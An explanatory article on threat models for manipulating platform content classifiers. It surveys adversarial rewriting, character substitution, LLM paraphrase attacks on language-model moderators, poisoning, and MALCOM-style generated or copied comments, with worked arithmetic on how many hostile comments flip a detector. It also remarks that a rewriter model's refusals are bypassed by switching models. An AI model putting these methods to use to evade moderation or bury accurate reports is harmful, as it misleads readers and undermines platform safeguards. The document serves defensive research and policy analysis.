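# How authors and third parties can manipulate content classifiers: threat models for platforms

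## What a content classifier reads, and who writes each part

Social media platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so they use software to help decide which ones to label, show to fewer people or remove. Part of that software is a content classifier, which assigns a post, article or account to a category, such as false, abusive or spam, and the platform acts on the result. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* explains that classifiers sort material by a given set of features.

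Some of those features come from the original author, the person or organisation that wrote or published the item. Others are third-party inputs, which are anything the classifier uses that came from someone other than the original author or the platform. For example, readers comment on a post, share it and report it, and the classifier can use this activity in its decision. Third-party inputs can make a classifier more accurate when people supply them honestly, but they also let strangers influence the decision.

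### One post, from publication to appeal

Suppose a Facebook Page falsely announces that a famous actor has died. *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (Silverman, 2019) used a hoax of this kind to explain how Facebook looked for misinformation. The text is short and reads like a real death notice. Several readers comment that they don't believe it, including one who saw the actor on stage that evening. A few users flag the post as false. The Page has posted hoaxes before.

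A classifier turns this material into a score. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes the company's score as a prediction of whether an independent fact-checker would call the post false. In the pipeline Meta (2022) described, one model makes a prediction about a post, and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. In the simplest design, the second system compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the death notice scores 0.4 on its text alone, and 0.8 once the classifier also counts the comments, the flags and the Page's record. If the threshold for a fact-check is 0.7, the post goes to a fact-checker only because of that additional material.

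Meta said in 2024 that it orders its queue for human reviewers by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely the post is to break the rules. Readers control how fast a post spreads by choosing whether to share it.

A verdict can affect more than the post that prompted it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reports that a "false" rating reduced future views by over 80% on average. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company also adds notices to identical and near-identical copies and restricts Pages that repeatedly share content with such ratings. In 2018, Facebook's classifier used a Page's history of spreading false news as one of its inputs, so one verdict could plausibly raise the score of the Page's next post.

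The last step is the appeal, which matters most to someone whose accurate post a classifier has wrongly penalised. Some evidence suggests that appeals work poorly. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cites a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, of 657 incidents between January and June 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, the group could document a response in 98, and nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses. The count includes only cases that one organisation recorded, and it doesn't show that each decision was wrong.

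### The decision as a function

The whole process fits in three lines:

score = f(text, account record, comments, shares, reports, ratings, retrieved pages; θ)

θ = train(past items, their labels)

action = rule(score, thresholds)

Here f is the classifier and θ are its parameters, the numbers learned in training. A given system may use only two or three of the inputs. Security depends on who can write to each one.

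| Input | Who can write to it | In the case of the death notice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images, links | The original author | The announcement itself |
| Account record | The author, through past posts; platform staff and fact-checkers, through past penalties | The Page's earlier hoaxes |
| Comments | Any reader, including the author | "I saw him on stage tonight" |
| Sharing records | Anyone who shares the post | Which accounts passed it on, and how fast |
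| Reports | Any user who flags the post | Flags for false information |
| Ratings | Volunteer or paid raters | A judgement that no other source confirms the death |
| Retrieved pages | Owners of outside websites, and anyone who can post on them | A news site that a language model looks up |
| Training data | Labellers and reviewers; indirectly, the people who wrote the posts, comments and reports in it | Old death notices marked true or false |
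| Thresholds and rules | Platform staff | The 0.7 needed for a fact-check |

The table sorts inputs by channel, which does not reveal who is behind them. An author can praise their own post through a sock puppet, an account that poses as an independent person but is run by someone with a hidden interest. The classifier processes the comment like any other third-party input. Authors who create or borrow accounts can therefore influence most of the inputs in the table, while a stranger normally cannot change those in the first row.

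### Naming the attacks

An attack can push a decision in either direction. A promotion attack makes the classifier pass an item it should have caught. For example, the Page's friends can fill the comments with condolences to make the false death notice look genuine. A demotion attack makes the classifier penalise an item it should have passed. For example, if the actor really has died, hostile accounts can call a newspaper's report a hoax in the comments below it.

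An author usually wants to promote their own items and can redraft them before anyone sees them. A third party can work for or against any item that accepts comments or reports, but only after it appears. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) studies a third-party attacker who has no control over the article and can only add comments to those already below it. Given an article x with comments C, the attacker appends further comments so that the classifier f, which reads x and the longer list, outputs the label the attacker chose. The attacker may want to promote fake news by having it labelled real, or demote real news by having it labelled fake. The paper suggests that someone could hire the attacker to do either.

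Attacks also differ in timing. The comments in those examples are decision-time attacks, also called evasion, which change the inputs to a finished classifier. A training-time attack, or poisoning, changes the data from which the classifier learns. For instance, a group might mislead reviewers into marking many accurate death notices as false, so that the next version of the classifier is more likely to label accurate ones false. Meta has said that it uses each reviewer's decision to train its technology, so a mistake in reviewing one post could affect how the technology classifies others.

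Attackers also differ in what they know:

- A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, like a former employee who kept a copy of the classifier.
- A grey-box attacker knows only the type of model, perhaps from a paper in which the platform's engineers described the design.
- A black-box attacker knows neither, like an ordinary commenter who sees only that some posts get labels.

A black-box attacker, who cannot inspect the classifier, can still train a surrogate model to stand in for it and hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the classifier. Le and colleagues made their black-box attacker weaker than usual by not letting it query the target, but stronger by assuming that the surrogate and the target share the same training data. They argue that the overlap would be large in practice, because reliably labelled fake news is scarce and fact-checkers publicise it. That is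 plausible for a detector trained on published fact-checks, but much less so for one trained on a platform's private record of reviewers' decisions.

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of targeted items that get the label the attacker wants. Studies differ on which items they count, which can change the rate a lot. Suppose a classifier already mistakes 30 of 100 fake articles for real ones. An attacker who does nothing has a success rate of 30% if all 100 articles count, but 0% if only the 70 correctly classified articles do.

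### Why designers use what readers supply

A post's text often doesn't show whether its claims are true, although these risks might make a platform prefer to judge by text alone. A false death notice and a true one can match word for word, and a reader who was at the theatre knows something that no analysis of the wording could reveal. Antonia Woodford, a product manager at Facebook, said in 2018 that there were "no clean signals about false news", which was why the company combined several weak ones.

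Designers also expect true and false stories to spread through different accounts, in a different order and at a different speed. A classifier can use these patterns even when it handles the post's language badly. Le and colleagues describe readers' responses as strong predictors in earlier research on fake news, and Penn State's *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments* says newer detectors added engagement and network features to the story's content to improve accuracy. Both sources concern data in which, as far as anyone knew, few commenters were trying to fool a detector. A signal that predicts well under those conditions can become unreliable once people have a reason to fake it.

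Readers' reports are unreliable even without an attacker. Facebook acknowledged that people mark a post as false because they disagree with it or dislike whoever posted it. A classifier that has learned to discount such reports may also resist a clumsy attack, but there is no reason to expect it to resist one that imitates sincere doubt.

### What Meta has said about its signals

In June 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, named three signals it used to predict false news in the United States: whether a Page that had spread a lot of false news was sharing the post, whether comments contained phrases of disbelief, and whether anyone had marked the post as false. The classifier's prediction determined whether the post went to fact-checkers. The weight of each signal varied by country. The company called user feedback one of the most important signals, but feedback could not start a fact-check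 by itself. By this account, a hostile commenter could at most help send an accurate post to a fact-checker, who would presumably clear it.

In December 2019 Facebook added paid community reviewers, contractors it hired through a partner. Under the pilot that Silverman announced, posts the model had picked out would go to these reviewers, who looked for sources that supported or contradicted the main claim. Fact-checkers saw the reviewers' collective assessment but still made the final decision.

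In Meta's later description, the signals have more power. *How fact-checking works*, which Meta updated in April 2025 and which covers countries outside the United States, still lists "false information" flags and comments expressing disbelief, and adds that Meta may temporarily show a suspected post lower in Feed before anyone reviews it. Comments could therefore help reduce an accurate post's audience. A later correction would recover little of that audience for news, because most people may see it in the first hours.

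This route has closed in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025) cited sources and an internal document in reporting that Meta told its ranking teams in January 2025 to stop penalising misinformation. Meta's own analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. The company declined to comment and pointed to earlier statements, one of which promised to drop most demotions based on predicted violations and to require greater confidence for the rest. Requiring greater confidence raises the threshold for demotion. Other things equal, a higher threshold makes promotion attacks easier and demotion attacks harder, because an attacker has to push the score further to get content demoted.

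Meta replaced its American fact-checking with Community Notes, in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. Their ratings determine what readers see beside a post. According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), a note does not affect who can see the post or how widely people can share it.

Meta still uses professional fact-checkers outside the United States, though perhaps not for long. Indicator reported at the start of 2026 that Meta had renewed many of their contracts to the end of the year, and that it had never disclosed exactly how a "false" rating reduces distribution. In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) described the test as a step toward replacing professional fact-checkers there.

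### Where the public record runs out

Meta's statements name signals but not their weights or the thresholds, and they don't show how other platforms' systems work. Even less is documented about the language models that are now taking over review. The Financial Times reported in June 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for some formats by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) mentions profile details and posting patterns as evidence of impersonation. It does not specify whether the models receive comments, shares or reports when they judge an ordinary post. Users can still report content, but Meta does not say whether a report only prompts a model to review the post or also counts as evidence against it.

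Meta's accuracy figures don't separate ordinary errors from errors that somebody caused on purpose. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta stated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. Because this is a percentage of everything posted, it doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also leaves out demotions. In November 2026 Meta claimed that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but Infobae found no description of the tests and no independent check.

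Most attack studies therefore test research models, which academics can train and inspect. That limits what their results can show about a platform. A typical comment-aware research model judges an article from its text and its readers' comments, then labels it "real" or "fake". An attack succeeds when the label flips. Facebook's 2018 classifier instead chose posts for a fact-checker to examine. Flipping its output would have kept a hoax out of the queue, which is a serious failure, or put a true story into it, which mostly wastes a fact-checker's time. The same flip does more damage on a system that demotes posts before reviewing them.

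## Attacks by the original author

In a promotion attack on their own item, the original author alters the text until the classifier accepts it, while keeping its message the same for readers. Researchers call the altered version an adversarial example. If the classifier f rejects the original text x, the author needs an altered text x′ that f accepts and that people understand as they would have understood x. Without the second condition the problem is trivial, since deleting the false claim also gets a post past the classifier.

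| Alteration | What changes in the classifier's input | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | Familiar words become rare character sequences | Readers must still recognise the words |
| Substituted words | Near-synonyms replace the words that weigh most in the score | Few synonyms are exact, and names have none |
| Added harmless text | The claim becomes a smaller part of a longer text | Readers may miss the claim |
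| Small distortions of fact | Very little, because the wording of a true report stays | Anyone who checks the facts can find the change |
| Imitated style | Tone, vocabulary and sentence structure | The item may lose the drama that made people share it |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Most of the wording | The rewrite can soften or blur the claim |

Distorting facts differs from the rest of the table, because the author starts with a true report and makes it false.

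### Early tests with altered facts

Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tested Fakebox, a detector that scored how closely an article resembled professional journalism. They took real articles that Fakebox had passed and changed the facts by hand. Replacing every "Walmart" with "Apple" in one article lowered its score by only 0.0073. Swapping subject and object, so that a gangster shoots a policeman instead of the reverse, did not change the score because the words and their frequencies stayed the same.

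They also spliced articles together. Mixing two unrelated articles that scored 0.72 and 0.77 produced one that scored 0.86. When they mixed an article that Fakebox had passed with one it had labelled biased, the result scored between the two. This suggests that an author could raise a suspicious article's score by adding harmless text. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) lists this kind of padding, in the form of distractor sentences, among the established attacks on language software.

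The evidence is thin because Zhou and colleagues made only a few examples and Fakebox was a weak target. It classified 80% of fake news correctly but only 44% of real news, excluding articles on which it was unsure. Still, the underlying problem isn't specific to Fakebox. Current language models do distinguish who shot whom, but, as with the death notice, the wording can't show which version is true.

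The same year, Horne, Nørregaard and Adalı published *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*. According to *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023), their paper examined how well text-based classifiers perform over time and under attacks that manipulate news sources.

Platforms can defend against distorted facts by looking them up. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the web for a claim and gives the results to a language model, which classifies the claim as truthful or manipulated. The tool was tested on 4,270 false items made from 2,500 recent headlines. It depends on search engines having indexed coverage of the event, which is a problem in the first minutes after an actor's supposed death. It also adds pages written by third parties to the model's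 input.

### Changing letters and words

A language model receives a code for each letter instead of seeing its shape. Two symbols that look alike on screen can have unrelated codes, so an author can change the model's input a lot while barely changing what a reader sees.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Chinese, where an author can also split a character into its visible parts. The researchers altered 980 texts and had 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge both versions. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points on average. Altering the words that decided the label, such as an insult, caused more errors than altering the words around them.

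The share of harmless posts that the models wrongly flagged also rose by 4.7 points, so odd spelling can count against an innocent author. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original texts, yet overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so some wrong decisions must have become right. Much of the effect was decisions changing in both directions, which an author can exploit only by trying several versions of a post.

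Two annotators recognised 99% of the altered characters without any context, partly because Wang and colleagues had already discarded alterations that people couldn't recognise. They also show that splitting too many characters makes a phrase hard for people to read, which limits how many changes an author can make.

Substituting words has a similar limit. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) discusses an altered fake-news story that got past a detector but was useless as fake news because it contained absurd invented names. Finding the right words to replace can also take thousands of queries to the classifier. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed only 50 queries, because they estimated that social media sites let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. With 50 queries, an established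 word-substitution attack changed a classifier's decision on 35% of short propaganda passages, but on none of the news articles, which averaged about 700 words.

### Imitating a trusted source

Many detectors learn the style of fake news, so an author can try to evade them by having a language model rewrite a story in a newspaper's style. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite test articles in the style of CNN, The New York Times, The Sun and the National Enquirer. They measured the drop in detector performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random real one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5.

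On a set of 774 political articles, rewriting lowered an ordinary detector's AUC from 0.94 to 0.85 on average. The CNN style lowered it most (0.81), but the style of the National Enquirer, a tabloid, also lowered it (0.86), as did a plain summary with no style instruction (0.85). The detector apparently had trouble with rewritten text in general, and a respectable tone added only a little to the effect. Park and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly whether each article was real or fake, and its score fell from 0.78 to between 0.60 and 0.71.

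These figures are not attack success rates, because Park and colleagues rewrote the real articles as well as the fake ones, whereas an attacker would rewrite only their own. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) also altered both kinds, using a language model to make fake stories more positive and real ones more negative while keeping the facts. Every detector tested was vulnerable.

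Park and colleagues defend the detector by training it on rewritten articles. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes 30 rewriting instructions, using data on how much earlier ones confused the detector. The system tries them on 30 articles and keeps three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. It then uses those three to rewrite the training articles and trains the detector on the results. The retrained detector scored 0.94 on the imitation attacks and 0.95 on unaltered articles. Against rewrites by a different model, Gemini-Pro, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary detector. But each imitation attack used one fixed instruction, and an author who kept revising against the new detector would be a harder test.

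### Paraphrasing with a limited number of tries

Przybyła and colleagues also used language models to search for a paraphrase that changes the classifier's decision. Their system splits a text into fragments, has a language model rephrase each one, and breaks the rephrasings into small changes. It applies these changes in different combinations, keeps the five versions that lower the classifier's confidence most, and continues until the decision changes or it has used its 50 queries.

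This method changed 44% of decisions on factual claims and 19% on news articles when used against a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. A cruder version that inserted whole rephrasings changed 64% and 30%, but usually strayed further from the original meaning. Classifiers built on newer and larger models were not necessarily more robust. The most effective instructions moved a text away from its usual style, making journalism informal and social media threads formal. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar wording makes classifiers less reliable, whatever its tone.

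Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts. Where they had a preference, they judged the paraphrase closer to the original meaning than the word-substitution version in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison doesn't establish that the paraphrases preserved the original meaning. The paraphrasing system also needs the classifier's numerical score, which platforms don't normally show to users. Przybyła and colleagues designed it this way partly so that it would be of little use to real attackers.

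*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a score from the system. The attacker learns only whether the system called a claim true or false, and gets ten tries. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The researchers tested the attack on four fact-checking systems that look up evidence, using 500 political statements, most of them false. As a defence, they had a language model simplify each text before the system checked it.

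| Target | Attack success, fixed instructions | Attack success, revised instructions | Attack success, revised instructions, after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact (web search and a language model) | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL (web search and a language model) | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Perplexity (commercial model with live search) | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ClaimBuster (older keyword matching) | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

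Rewriting alone accounted for most of the success, and revising the instructions helped most against in-context learning (ICL). ClaimBuster's figures make it look less accurate than it is, because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, whereas a platform could send such cases to a human reviewer.

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and full of words such as "might" and "reportedly". This hedging casts doubt on the results, because "the actor has reportedly died" is a weaker claim than "the actor has died", and a fact-checker could reasonably judge it differently. Software checked that each rewrite kept the original's meaning, using thresholds that the researchers had set from human judgements of other texts, but no person evaluated the successful rewrites.

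The simplifier removes ambiguous qualifiers, which defends against an author who added them to confuse the system. But it could also remove "reportedly" from a careful reporter's post, leaving a flat assertion that the classifier then marks as false. A platform would need to measure how many honest posts this harms before using the simplifier.

### Rewriting against language-model moderators

The largest recent test, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), concerns ordinary moderation. It uses 5,002 Chinese posts from e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms, covering advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam. The researchers grouped similar posts and had a language model develop one rewriting strategy per group over 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and another model judged the harmful intent still recognisable.

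Seven leading language models missed 38.4% of the posts as originally written and 80.3% after rewriting. GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 31.7% to 73.1%. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average miss rate of 62.5% after rewriting, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7%. Fine-tuning three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform hardly helped. One model's miss rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, and the other two did slightly worse than before.

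The starting figure of 38.4% is a poor guide to moderation in general, because every post in the collection had already escaped a platform's moderation before users reported it. The increase is more informative, but it depends on the attacking model receiving the moderator's written reasons as well as its verdict after each round. A user whose post disappears usually learns much less, and a user whose post the platform quietly demotes may learn nothing. Jian and colleagues also did not measure how often the moderators blocked harmless posts, so a stricter moderator could look better on this test just by blocking more posts of every kind.

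Success also depended on which model the attacker used for rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for GPT-5.5, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused or produced policy-compliant text. An author can get around that safeguard by choosing a less restrictive model.

### What holds an author back

An author who alters a post to evade a classifier must still make it understandable to readers, which constrains some authors more than others. A spammer needs readers to find a contact address, which leaves something specific to detect, while someone spreading a rumour may be content with a vague version. Even if readers can work out the meaning, a post that takes effort to decipher will probably persuade fewer people.

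Penalties for failed attempts fall on the author's account. Twelve rounds of rewriting on a live platform could mean a string of blocked posts from one account, and Meta restricts Pages that repeatedly share content rated false. Authors can reduce this risk by testing rewrites elsewhere. When Jian and colleagues tried rewrites developed against one leading model on another, 49% to 55% still succeeded without further changes. An author could therefore use a public model as a surrogate for the platform's classifier and submit only the finished version. The penalties also matter little to an author with a new account and no followers.

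Rewriting a post does not change the account's past behaviour. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), researchers altered bots' posts to match how people use links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The AUC of a text-based bot detector fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while that of a detector based on account behaviour stayed at 0.981. The second score could not have changed, because the test did not alter account behaviour, but it shows why a platform might combine the two detectors. An author who expects a platform to do this can also change their behaviour, or use sock puppets to add favourable comments.

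Authors can often change a text after publishing it. Facebook and Reddit let users edit the text of a post, and a publisher can change an article on its own website while the link on the platform stays the same. An author could publish a harmless version, wait for the classifier to pass it, and then insert a false claim. This works only if the platform doesn't score the post again after an edit or, for a link, doesn't fetch the page again.

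Rescoring a post after an edit can still produce a wrong score if the classifier also reads comments. Some comments may refer to the earlier version, so sincere approval of a harmless text could count in favour of the false one that replaced it. A platform could ignore comments older than the last edit, but then an author could make the classifier disregard readers' objections by changing a single word.

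Commenters face different constraints from authors. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong et al., 2025) treats the publisher's text and the comments below it as separate attack surfaces. A commenter can paraphrase their comments as freely as an author can paraphrase an article, and a failed attempt risks only the commenter's account, even when the article belongs to someone else.

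## Attacks through reader comments

A hostile comment can change a classifier's decision only if the classifier gives comments some weight, as comment-aware detectors do by design. *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes one such detector, which other researchers have since attacked repeatedly.

### How dEFEND combines an article with its comments

dEFEND turns each sentence of the article and each comment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then compares every comment with every sentence. If the sentence vectors are the columns of a matrix S and the comment vectors are the columns of C, the comparison is

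F = tanh(CᵀWS)

Here W is a matrix that the detector learns in training, and tanh maps each result into the range from −1 to 1. Each entry of F measures how strongly one comment relates to one sentence. The detector uses F to give every sentence and every comment an attention weight, which determines how much that sentence or comment counts. The comments' weights add up to 1, so a new comment reduces the total weight of the existing ones. dEFEND then adds up the weighted sentences and the weighted comments separately, and uses both totals to calculate the probability that the article is fake.

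In the false death notice example, the comment "I saw him on stage tonight" bears directly on the sentence announcing the death, so it should get more weight than a row of sad faces. But the weight doesn't depend on whether the comment is true or who wrote it. Shu and colleagues left the credibility of commenters to future work. If the actor really has died, a liar can post the same sentence, and it may get just as much weight.

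The weights are also only a rough guide to relevance. In one of the paper's examples, a story claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. The comment with the highest weight, 0.0160, pointed out that a president has no power to do that. An unrelated sentence fragment got half that weight, 0.0080.

Comments help detectors when people write them sincerely. Shu and colleagues tested several detectors on articles that two fact-checking sites had rated: 415 from PolitiFact and 5,816 from GossipCop, which covered celebrity news.

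| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy, PolitiFact | Accuracy, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | Article only | 83.7% | 74.2% |
| HPA-BLSTM | Comments only | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| dEFEND | Both | 90.4% | 80.8% |

The researchers kept only articles with at least three comments, which favours detectors that use comments. It is still striking that a detector that used comments but not the article did slightly better than one that used only the article.

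The dEFEND paper also reports an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system and measures the loss. The results are given in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most fake articles and rarely mislabels real ones. Without the comments, dEFEND did worse, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Without the article, its F1 fell by 4.2% on PolitiFact and 18.2% on GossipCop. The small loss on PolitiFact is a security concern because if the detector works nearly as well from comments alone, people who control the comments may be able to override the article.

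### How many hostile comments it takes

dEFEND's weights are hard to follow by hand, but a simpler detector shows how the number of comments matters:

score = a + w × (mean comment score)

Here a is the score of the article's text, and w determines how much the comments count. Suppose a is −1, w is 2, and the detector labels an article fake if its score is above 0. A newspaper accurately reports the actor's death, and five readers leave neutral comments, which score 0. Hostile accounts then post comments that call the report a hoax and score +2 each.

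With one hostile comment, the mean is 2/6, or 0.33, and the article's score is −0.33. With two, the mean is 4/7, or 0.57, and the score rises to 0.14, so the detector now labels an accurate report fake.

In general, n neutral and k hostile comments have a mean of 2k/(n + k). The score is above 0 when 4k > n + k, or k > n/3. An article with 50 neutral comments therefore needs 17 hostile ones to score above 0, while an article with no neutral comments needs only one. The attackers must write more than a quarter of all the comments.

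This favours attackers who comment early. They also benefit if the detector reads only a fixed number of comments, as in the tests by Le and colleagues, which used the first ten below each article. In the example, three hostile comments among the first ten would be enough, however many sincere ones followed.

Readers who actively support the article make the attack harder. If the five readers had mentioned the family's statement, in comments that scored −1 each, the attackers would have needed six comments instead of two. A platform can also make the attack harder by capping each comment's score or using the median instead of the mean.

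The original author, however, can change *a* by rewriting the article, which may be enough to manipulate the classifier. Other people's comments don't make the rewriting any harder, however many there are.

### MALCOM: comments trained to change a label

Le and colleagues built the comment generator MALCOM in 2020, before language models that write convincing comments on request were widely available. They therefore trained their own generator, with two further components to guide it.

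The generator writes a comment one word at a time, based on the article, the words so far and a random input that varies the result. It learns to do this from real comments.

The style module makes the comments look ordinary. It contains a second network that learns to distinguish real comments from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. The module also steers the comments toward the topics of the articles' titles.

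The attack module contains a fake-news detector. The system adds a generated comment to an article, measures how far the detector's output is from the label the attacker wants, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. Training alternates between the system's goals, which count equally. After training, the system writes several comments for each article and keeps the one most closely related to the article.

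The style module was necessary because a generator optimized only for the attacker's label soon repeated the same few words. When the attack module contained the target detector itself, adding the style module lowered the success rate on GossipCop articles only slightly, from 98.6% to 98.1%.

For the black-box tests, Le and colleagues put a surrogate model in the attack module and tried the resulting comments on five other detectors. One of these was, like the surrogate, a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes comments in order. The tests used 4,792 articles from GossipCop and 5,476 items from PHEME, a collection of rumours and accurate reports about nine breaking news events. The results for making GossipCop articles pass as real were as follows.

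| Detector | Accuracy without an attack | "Baseline" | One copied real comment | MALCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 70% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 96.3% |
| CNN | 74% | 49.9% | 68.8% | 94.1% |
| CSI, without network data | 65% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 91.1% |
| TextCNN | 68% | 54.8% | 77.4% | 87.6% |
| dEFEND | 76% | 65.2% | 80.2% | 91.2% |

Penn State announced that MALCOM had fooled five leading detectors more than 93% of the time, but the table suggests a smaller effect. The paper doesn't define its baseline, which is most likely the share of articles that had the attacker's preferred label before the attack. If so, about half of the reported successes would have happened anyway. MALCOM raised dEFEND's figure from 65.2% to 91.2%, which would mean it changed about three quarters of the labels that still needed changing. On PHEME, it raised the figure from 54.3% to 76.0%, or just under half of what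 remained.

The detectors were also weak before any attack, with accuracy between 61% and 78% across the two collections. A detector that often has low confidence in its predictions is easier to fool. The modified CSI classified articles from their comments alone.

Le and colleagues took these measurements on articles with no existing comments, which is also the easiest case in the averaging example. The surrogate was trained on the same data as its targets and, except in the case of CSI, used the same ready-made software to turn the article into numbers. An outsider attacking a platform's private classifier would have none of these advantages, so the black-box average of about 90% is probably close to an upper limit for this method.

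Demotion worked as well as promotion, at least when the attacker had full access to the detector. Le and colleagues changed "real" labels to "fake" with a success rate of about 92% on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. In one case, a detector correctly labeled a Guardian article real, then switched to fake after the attack system added a comment saying that some man had been a conservative a few months earlier. The comment didn't dispute the article or insult anyone, so a human moderator looking for sabotage would have had no reason to remove it.

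### Filters and human reviewers

A platform could screen comments before they reach the detector. Le and colleagues tested a filter that removed any comment with more than one suspicious spelling, along with comments that strayed too far from the article's topic. It cut the success of two older attacks, which alter letters or words in a copied comment, by about two thirds. MALCOM did best against the filter because its style module had trained it to produce correctly spelled, on-topic comments.

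However, the filter's spelling check alone removed about a third of the real comments in the test. An attacker who uses a spellchecker passes such a filter more easily than a reader typing on a phone, so the filter could increase the proportion of hostile comments among those that remain.

The researchers also varied the number of existing comments, up to 20. In a white-box test on GossipCop, MALCOM succeeded at least 80% of the time when the number of hostile comments was 40% of the number of existing ones. The next-best method needed as many hostile comments as existing ones. For an article with 20 comments, MALCOM's ratio means adding eight, or 29% of the new total, close to the quarter in the averaging example. At the same ratio, an attacker would have to post 800 comments on an article with 2,000, but the experiment doesn't show whether the ratio holds at that scale.

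People had trouble recognising the generated comments. Le and colleagues recruited more than 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants correctly identified a machine-written comment in 61% of 46 answers in one test, and a human one in 58% of 56 answers in another. When they saw one of each, they picked out the machine-written comment in 54% of 120 answers. None of these results differed significantly from guessing, but with so few answers, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

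Le and colleagues estimated that reviewers this accurate would remove 60% of the hostile comments, which would still leave enough for a success rate of 80%. The estimate is generous to the reviewers because it ignores the honest comments they would delete by mistake. If an article had 20 hostile and 20 honest comments, reviewers as accurate as those in the study would keep eight hostile comments and about twelve honest ones. The hostile comments would then amount to about 69% of the honest ones, well above the 40% MALCOM needed.

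A classifier that Le and colleagues trained on 91 features of word use did somewhat better, distinguishing MALCOM's comments from real ones with 68% accuracy, give or take 10 points. It would have removed about 70% of the generated comments and 30% of the real ones, leaving six hostile comments and 14 honest ones in the same example.

### Copying a comment that a person wrote

MALCOM's results also include a much simpler attack, in which someone copies a real comment from a related article that already has the label they want and posts it under their target. Even when Le and colleagues chose such a comment at random, it raised the share of GossipCop articles that dEFEND accepted from 65.2% to 80.2%. That was more than half of MALCOM's gain, and it didn't require training a generator.

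In the 2024 extended abstract *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Koren, Underwood and colleagues describe a more careful way of choosing the comment. They first measure how much each comment, on its own, changes the detector's confidence that the article where it originally appeared is fake, compared with showing the detector no comments. To promote a fake article, they add one comment from a real article that lowered this confidence, and to demote a real article, they add one from a fake article that raised it.

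The team tried both generic comments and comments about the target's topic. They attacked dEFEND, TextCNN and the general-purpose language model RoBERTa, using articles from GossipCop and PolitiFact. They counted only articles that the detector had classified correctly before the attack, so their success rate is a stricter measure than one with a baseline of about 50%.

In nearly every case, the copied comments matched or outperformed both MALCOM and random copying, whether the researchers chose them by querying the target or by using a surrogate. Comments on the same topic worked particularly well for promoting fake news. TextCNN, the least accurate detector at 69%, was the easiest to fool. dEFEND resisted the attacks better than RoBERTa, although both were more than 80% accurate, so platforms can't use a detector's accuracy on unmanipulated data to predict how well it will resist attacks.

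The abstract ranks the methods but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often one copied comment is enough. Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2025) later published a full journal article under the same title. As in the averaging example, the attack was more effective on articles with no earlier comments.

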